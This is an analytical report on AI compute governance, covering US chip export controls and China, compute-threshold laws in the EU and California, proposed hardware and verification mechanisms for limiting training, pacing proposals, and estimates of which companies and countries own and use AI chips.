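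Washington is only partly responsible for Nvidia's losses in China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that none had gone through by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, and that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia announced the end of these sales on 17 November, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

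Under the American approvals, each Chinese company could buy up to 100,000 H200s. For ten companies, that is up to 1 million chips, or slightly more compute than Huawei will produce in 2026. Nvidia might not have had that many to sell. Even so, part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's choice, so the shortage is a poor measure of what American controls achieved.

Chinese developers can reach foreign users without exporting chips by publishing their models' weights. A company in Brazil or Germany can then run a model on its own hardware, which is usually American, so the developer needs no data centres abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats open models as a deliberate part of China's industrial strategy. A shortage of compute may encourage this strategy, because the users supply the chips. Nobody can measure this use accurately,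 since developers cannot see copies running on private servers. But to the extent that it is growing, the controls have limited the spread of Chinese chips much more than the spread of Chinese AI.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* contends that they led China to intensify its subsidised development, which could produce technology that surpasses today's best. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) similarly suggests that the controls might be accelerating China's progress in AI models.

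*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, replies that the Chinese Communist Party wanted technological self-reliance before the United States restricted any AI chip exports. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports supports this view, because the government kept protecting Huawei even when American chips were available. IFP had predicted that China would create artificial demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sold.

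Both sides can be right, because one is mostly describing China's leaders and the other its AI companies. The leaders wanted domestic chips all along. The companies preferred Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, and without the controls most would have had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks more work of this kind could gradually improve Huawei's software, as demanding customers once helped improve Nvidia's. But it also finds that this process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

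Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disputes the case for selling chips to Chinese developers to keep them dependent on Nvidia. The H200 policy provides little evidence of what a steady supply would have done, because it was brief and mostly unused, and Beijing did not let its companies buy freely.

The evidence is clearer that the controls changed the direction of Chinese investment. SMIC cannot print much finer circuits, so Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, using machines that bond pieces of silicon together. Export controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of the machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia may have stacked chips on a more advanced process by 2028. Substitution is under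 way, but Epoch AI doubts that it will close the gap this decade.

### Why the effects may come late

Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips make it hard to date the effect of the controls. For the past four years, Chinese companies have relied partly on compute that the rules were supposed to deny them. If they lose these sources, the same rules could have a much larger effect in 2027 than in 2025.

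One test of the controls is how many chips with HBM Huawei ships in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce at most about 1 million H100-equivalents in any year to 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, not counting chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. If Huawei ships far more than that, either Chinese memory makers have advanced faster than expected or a lot of foreign memory is still getting past the controls. Analysts could tell which by opening some of the chips and checking where the parts came from, which is how they found TSMC dies and Korean memory in Huawei's earlier chips.

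Comparing American and Chinese models will give less clear evidence of whether the controls have worked. In July 2025 AI Frontiers suggested that the gap might grow over the following year or two as American companies built larger clusters, although the trend until then suggested otherwise. The gap in Epoch AI's scores has so far changed little. A wider gap in 2027 would support the CSIS view that the controls limit Chinese developers in the long run, but better American algorithms or tighter protection against distillation could also widen it. To separate these causes, analysts would need to know how much compute each developer used, and fewer developers now publish enough to estimate it.

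### How much a delay is worth

People who agree on all these measurements can still disagree about whether a lag of four to eight months justifies the policy. If an AI system soon gives its owner a decisive and lasting advantage, being first by half a year could matter more than anything else. CSIS describes American planners who expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence to dominate for a century. If no such system is near, China will have today's best capabilities within the year, and the United States will have lost sales and strained its alliances for a short delay.

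AISI points out that a short lead also has a more modest use, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up and can exploit them. This use depends on the lag in months, which has shortened even though the gap in scores has barely changed. The gap in scores matters more for military or commercial rivalry. As progress accelerates, each month of lead represents a larger gap in capability, so the United States could keep the same advantage with a shorter lead.

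The controls may matter most if AI's value lies mainly in how widely a country can use it, because wide use takes a lot of inference, and inference takes chips. Chatham House, by contrast, argues that using AI widely across an economy increasingly matters as much as building the best model, and treats this as a reason to rely less on chip controls. Small specialised models would need fewer chips, which would favour China. But if companies want thousands of AI agents working all day, a country with a few per cent of its rival's chip production will struggle to run them, however good its models are.

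## Using compute to regulate AI developers

Export controls determine who can get AI chips. A government can also use compute to regulate developers that already have plenty of it, including those in its own country. Sastry and colleagues describe three ways of doing this, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is training which models, and on what scale. A government can estimate this from public information about chips, require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep a register of who owns each chip. Allocation means steering compute towards some developers or uses and away from others. India does this by subsidising GPU time for approved users. A government that wanted to slow AI progress could limit the compute used to build stronger models. Enforcement means using chips, or the companies that operate them, to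 stop a developer from breaking the rules. A cloud company might close the developer's account, or a chip might stop working without a valid licence.

Enforcement gives a government much more power than visibility does. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. The laws passed so far mostly aim at visibility.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Before a model is trained, its developer knows roughly how much compute the training will take, but nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model will be.

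President Biden set the first important threshold in an executive order in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and had to share the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA had a lower threshold of 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

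The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

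California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model.

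To see what these numbers mean in practice, suppose a developer trains a model on H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, it would cost about $176 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $18 million. Both thresholds therefore exempt nearly every university and most startups.

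### What thresholds miss

Some very capable models also fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with less than half the compute of the EU threshold, and that GPT-5's training compute was probably above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Such cases will become more common as training becomes more efficient, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that have today's frontier capabilities. It will also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, because the largest runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold equal to today's largest run will be a sixteenth of the largest run two years from now.

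Regulators can revise the compute threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on their aim, as with the thresholds for chips. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, which would keep the law focused on the largest developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) instead proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models. That would track capability better, but it would also bring smaller developers under the rules each time algorithms improved.

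Thresholds also leave out inference, including the extra compute that developers use to improve a finished model's answers.

Distillation creates another gap. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Under SB 53 the developer would still have duties because it trained the teacher, but it would not have to publish a report on the smaller model. A developer that uses another company's model as the teacher, as the US government alleges happened with some Chinese models, may have no duties.

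Ansari quotes Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This is a good argument against treating every model below a threshold as safe, but a weaker one against using compute to decide which developers have to answer questions, because the companies with the largest training runs are still mostly the ones with the most capable models.

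### Duties for data-centre operators

The threshold laws rely on figures that developers report themselves. Data-centre operators could check these figures independently, because they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long for billing.

Biden's order required owners of computing clusters to report any that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. It also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when Trump revoked the order. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives operators a new reason to investigate who owns their customers, but only to identify Chinese ownership.

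Ansari describes "know your customer" duties for operators, similar to those banks have to prevent money laundering. An operator would verify a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose before selling it a large amount of compute. Under a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that Ansari cites, the operator would also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. It could do this without seeing the customer's code or data. In the example above, a 10^26 run takes about 70 million chip-hours, so an operator might warn the regulator at 35 million.

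A customer can avoid such a warning by splitting a training run between operators. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have hidden its 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. To catch this, competing cloud companies would have to share information about their customers.

Splitting is harder for larger models, because the sites must keep exchanging intermediate results. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion word fragments, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The methods are improving, but splitting is not yet an easy way to hide a frontier run.

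Identification duties also add little where the developer owns the data centre, because a company such as Google would be reporting on itself. The duties would be most useful for finding developers that nobody was watching, and less useful for checking the few well-known ones.

### Hardware that reports or limits computation

Stronger checks would depend on the chips. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware. The ratings are based on published research, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table groups some of the mechanisms by purpose.

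| Purpose | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research | Only a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Billing records, power meters | Customer identification, chip registers | Tamper-resistant counters on chips | |
| Workload verification | Inspections of data centres | Checks that use chips' existing security features | Proof of how a developer trained a model | |
| Licensing | Legal registration of large runs | | Chips that need a renewable licence | Runs that need several governments' digital signatures |
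| Throttling | Suspension of cloud customers | Limits on the size of networked clusters | Remote slowdown or shutdown | Limits on chip-to-chip links built into chips |

Nearly all the mechanisms in the first column depend on people and paperwork, and they work if the operator cooperates or inspectors can get in. Most of the mechanisms that would work against an uncooperative owner are in the last two columns.

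An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner may be able to alter their readings. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the main obstacle. However, Ansari suspects that circuits this small could not also hold the defences they would need against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

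A counter also measures the work of only one chip, so to measure a whole training run the regulator would have to know which chips worked together and on what. In the example, each of the 100,000 chips performs 10^21 FLOP. A developer could double the size of the run by using 200,000 chips, without changing the count on any of them.

**Workload verification.** Software can classify what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms would be a problem. If a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time checked 1,000 customers, ten of whom were secretly training a model, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

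A more reliable method is to have the developer save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record the data used in each interval. An inspector then repeats the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and checks that the results match. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days. The inspector would also need a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's most valuable secrets, and researchers have not yet shown that the method is secure against a developer who forges the records.

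**Licensing.** A licensed chip would work only while it held a current digital certificate from a regulator. In one version Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea is not new. The hard part is stopping a determined owner from removing the lock.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested throttling as a gentler alternative to an off-switch. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran calculations typical of a language model. Cutting the capacity of one shared cache to an eighth slowed input processing by up to 80%. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed output generation by 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or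 less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The extra circuits would be tiny, but Ma and Forzani have not built them into a real chip. They also leave open who or what would decide that a model had become dangerous enough to slow down. They tested throttling on running finished models, so their results provide little evidence of how well it would limit training.

Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. Chips sold before the mechanisms are ready would lack them. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those older chips will make up only about 2% of total compute four years after the new ones go on sale. But that 2% would be millions of chips, and 100,000 H100s are enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month. Ruling out secret training would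 therefore require tracking the old chips too.

### Agreements to slow or stop training

Some people want to use these tools to slow or temporarily stop AI development. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from the campaign group PauseAI, propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed size. It would combine chip registers, customer identification, limits on chip production and hardware that stops at a set number of operations. They acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is in place.

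States would join such an agreement only if they could tell whether their rivals were obeying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how that might work. Inspectors would first locate the chips, by visiting data centres or through location checks. Each data centre would then report what its chips had done, and inspectors would verify enough of the record to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

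This requires a very high standard of proof. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 290,000 H100-days. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days in a month, so inspectors would have to verify over 90% of them to rule out a banned run. If a developer spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of the site's 36.5 million chip-days.

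Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with the outside. Each group could still serve customers, because text going to and from users takes only a few bytes per word fragment. In ordinary training, a model with a trillion weights produces about 2 terabytes of adjustments at each step, which the slow connection could not carry. Limiting connections this way would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues point to research that cuts the bandwidth needed for training a hundredfold, according to Ansari, so the limit would have to be very tight.

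Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a design in which a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, enforces agreed rules. They suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, and over 99% if there were 5,000. Such inspections would protect well against secret training, which takes many chips, but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to copy out a model's weights.

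Export controls make such an agreement easier in one respect. They keep most compute in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

### Proposals to pace American developers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. He also writes that the government should be able to block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable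 model to help build the next one.

This goes well beyond current law, which lets developers train any model they like if they report on it. The government would act on evidence of risk rather than the size of a training run, so this is not a compute limit. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power but doubts that risk assessment is good enough yet to avoid contested judgement calls. The group would rather limit compute directly.

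*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that AI developers spend on research to make models more capable. Developers would disclose how they divide their compute between this research, safety work and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's illustrative example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capability research, and a 15% cap would cut that about fourfold. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year.

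That estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress, so it depends heavily on assumptions that other forecasters dispute. The effect of the cap would also probably be temporary. If a developer's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's stock, 15% of it would be as much compute as the original 64% after about a year and a half. To keep research compute down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the absolute amount.

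California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, is a bill of this kind. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, starting in April 2027, and would make them wait before using new models for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the sponsors on the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but point out a serious gap. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and they think a new model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that developers could still use during a delay of several months. A developer could therefore do much of its research with small, efficient models. The bill also doesn't require independent checks of compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap would begin. It does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait.

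Regulators would also have to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything a developer does, but this would not exempt safety research or serving customers. They propose exempting both, and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Developers would have a strong incentive to relabel their experiments as exempt, so auditors would need access to detailed information about what each job was for.

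Federal legislation may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have backed calls for an AI bill but may face resistance from the White House. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that governments will eventually try to pace AI but that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice.

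### Surveillance, abuse and entrenchment

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute can threaten personal privacy and leak commercial secrets. They would exempt small-scale computing, which addresses much of the concern about personal privacy because individuals don't train models using 10^25 operations. The exemption does less to protect companies' secrets. A developer's total chip-hours reveal little more than a bill would, but an audit of what each job was for could reveal its research plans. Secure hardware might one day let developers prove they followed the rules without revealing anything else, but until then stronger verification will mean less privacy.

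A government could also abuse its power over compute. Officials who can shut down chips remotely could use that power against critics, or against a foreign country whose hospitals and banks depend on those chips. Some proposals would make this harder by requiring the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail, and a few governments could block a legitimate use as easily as a dangerous one. Reporting duties carry much less of this risk because they don't let officials switch anything off. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would help in a country with independent courts but do little to reassure foreign buyers.

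Critics also suspect that large developers want rules that keep rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation when Amodei made the proposal in June. The thresholds in current law give the accusation little support, since a developer that can spend $176 million on a training run can afford to write a safety report. A cap on research gives it more support, because an established developer could use the other 85% of its compute to serve customers, while a well-funded newcomer with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. SB 27 would exempt newcomers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, but one trying to catch up with the leaders quickly would not qualify.

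The most basic objection is that a government cannot enforce limits on computation that it cannot identify. Ansari cites Milton Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. This is persuasive for small models and for inference, which can run on widely available hardware, but less so for frontier training while that still needs tens of thousands of scarce chips. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often make up for technology that does not exist yet by counting chips, installing cameras and checking cables. A government can order such inspections at home, but an agreement between the United States and China would require each side to let the other's inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

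## Measuring who owns and who uses the world's compute

Rules that work through hardware apply to whoever controls the chips, and many chips involve more than one company. Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI rents them. Epoch AI lists these chips under Oracle when it counts owners and under OpenAI when it counts users. In a count by country, they are part of the United States total.

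The renter decides what the chips compute, but the owner decides who gets them when the contract ends, and the host country's government can inspect the building or cut off its electricity. Many companies have several roles at once. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. According to Synergy Research figures in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), only 60% of hyperscalers' data-centre capacity is in buildings they built and own.

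### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Cloud companies do not publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI starts with chip designers' sales and divides them among buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because those companies kept nearly all of them through 2025. Nvidia's are harder to assign because Nvidia does not say how much each of its largest customers buys, only that the top four or five account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue.

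Financial analysts fill that gap. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, equivalent to just over a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta, the next largest buyer. Epoch AI averages such estimates and checks them against the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia received a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI boom.

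A share of revenue is also not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than neoclouds do. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, their chips per dollar exceed the market average by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 0.5, that is 1.03 to 1.06, so the correction is small.

A bigger problem is that most of the analysts' estimates cover 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Epoch AI therefore had to extrapolate the split for 2025, the year in which Nvidia sold most of the chips now in use.

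CoreWeave's total is more reliable because the company discloses its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing the power it added by the power each type of chip uses gives about 497,000 GPUs in operation. Including chips awaiting installation, the total is 852,000 H100-equivalents. At typical rental prices, the running chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

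### The largest owners

These estimates are for the end of 2025, when chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded and come from Network World, which took them from Epoch AI's data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12–13% |
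| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | 16% |

The five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscale operators hold a much smaller share of total data-centre capacity, which Synergy Research puts at 48% and expects to reach 67% by 2031.

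Google leads because of its TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Meta and Microsoft also design chips for their own use, but Epoch AI leaves these out because there are far fewer of them.

An earlier Epoch AI release put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. A correction probably explains most of the difference between that estimate and the later one. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the total for "other" owners, which made the world total about 1 million H100-equivalents too high. Lowering the world total from 21 million to 20 million would raise the share of the five companies, which own 14.2 million, from 68% to 71%.

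The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the top five. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its compute, has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, with about a gigawatt due in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt is about 600,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 1.4 million H100s. If all those chips arrive, Anthropic will own more compute than Oracle did at the end of 2025.

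### The largest users

OpenAI owns very little compute, but it may have used more than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had available for research, training and inference. The last column of the table compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

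| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

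Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute in use. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which concluded in May that the five probably used less than half. The main uncertainty is how much compute was running. If chips took two quarters to enter operation instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were in use, and the five developers' share would be closer to half.

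The rest had many uses. Meta and Google run large models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show users, and these models may use about half of Meta's compute. Other companies train smaller language models, run open-weight ones, or work on images, biology and robotics.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's sales mix to estimate how many chips that capacity represents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

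The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo to investors from its competitor OpenAI, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips, or the memo may be wrong.

The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, involves more guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind's models use part of that half too, because businesses reach them through Google's cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so its share of the whole is

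0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

or about 1.6 million. Only the even split between cloud and other uses comes from Google. The company owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet its own laboratory may have had less than OpenAI.

The user of compute is also hard to define when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Anthropic pays for the compute that runs its models on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI thinks its estimate for OpenAI probably excludes that compute. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

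Even fewer figures are available on how developers use their compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, with close to 900,000 H100-equivalents going to research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that compute thresholds measure. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI doesn't give a split for the other three developers.

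Rentals can change who uses compute without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone provides about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month, although Google already owned more AI compute than anyone else.

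### Whether frontier developers will use most of it

Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's compute to keep rising because their compute has been growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and each dollar buys more computing power every year (You).

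Epoch AI's illustration starts with the two companies at 20% of the total. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. It would rise faster if the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in November. The two companies had about 18% of operating compute at the end of 2025, by the September estimates, so they would pass half in the spring of 2028.

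This growth cannot last, because a company that already uses most of the world's chips can't grow faster than the chip supply, and sales of new computing power are growing only about 2.5-fold a year. To keep frontier developers growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

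Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute shifting toward the leading developers. Competing uses could slow that shift, since Meta and Google earn a lot from their recommendation systems and have little reason to accept a low price for the chips that run them. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* also projected that use would concentrate in the leading developers, with a share of 15–20% for the largest two or three.

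### How countries compare

Estimates from a 2025 Epoch AI dataset give the United States about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. The dataset listed only individual supercomputers that researchers could find, which made up an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Newer figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China are a better guide because they cover the compute delivered worldwide since 2022.

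Counting chips by owner rather than by user makes China's share look smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. Counting by user would raise it further, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, as ByteDance does from Oracle. Epoch AI has no such count for China yet, because its data on users covers only American developers.

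American companies own more compute than the United States hosts. CoreWeave, xAI and the five hyperscalers together held about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

Surveys of individual sites show where the largest clusters are, but they miss most of the world's compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites in July, three of them in China, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. Those two numbers imply a world total of 44 million, but at 2.6-fold annual growth, chip designers would have sold only about 32 million by then. The discrepancy probably arises because the 12 million includes sites still under construction, while the 27% covers only those already running.

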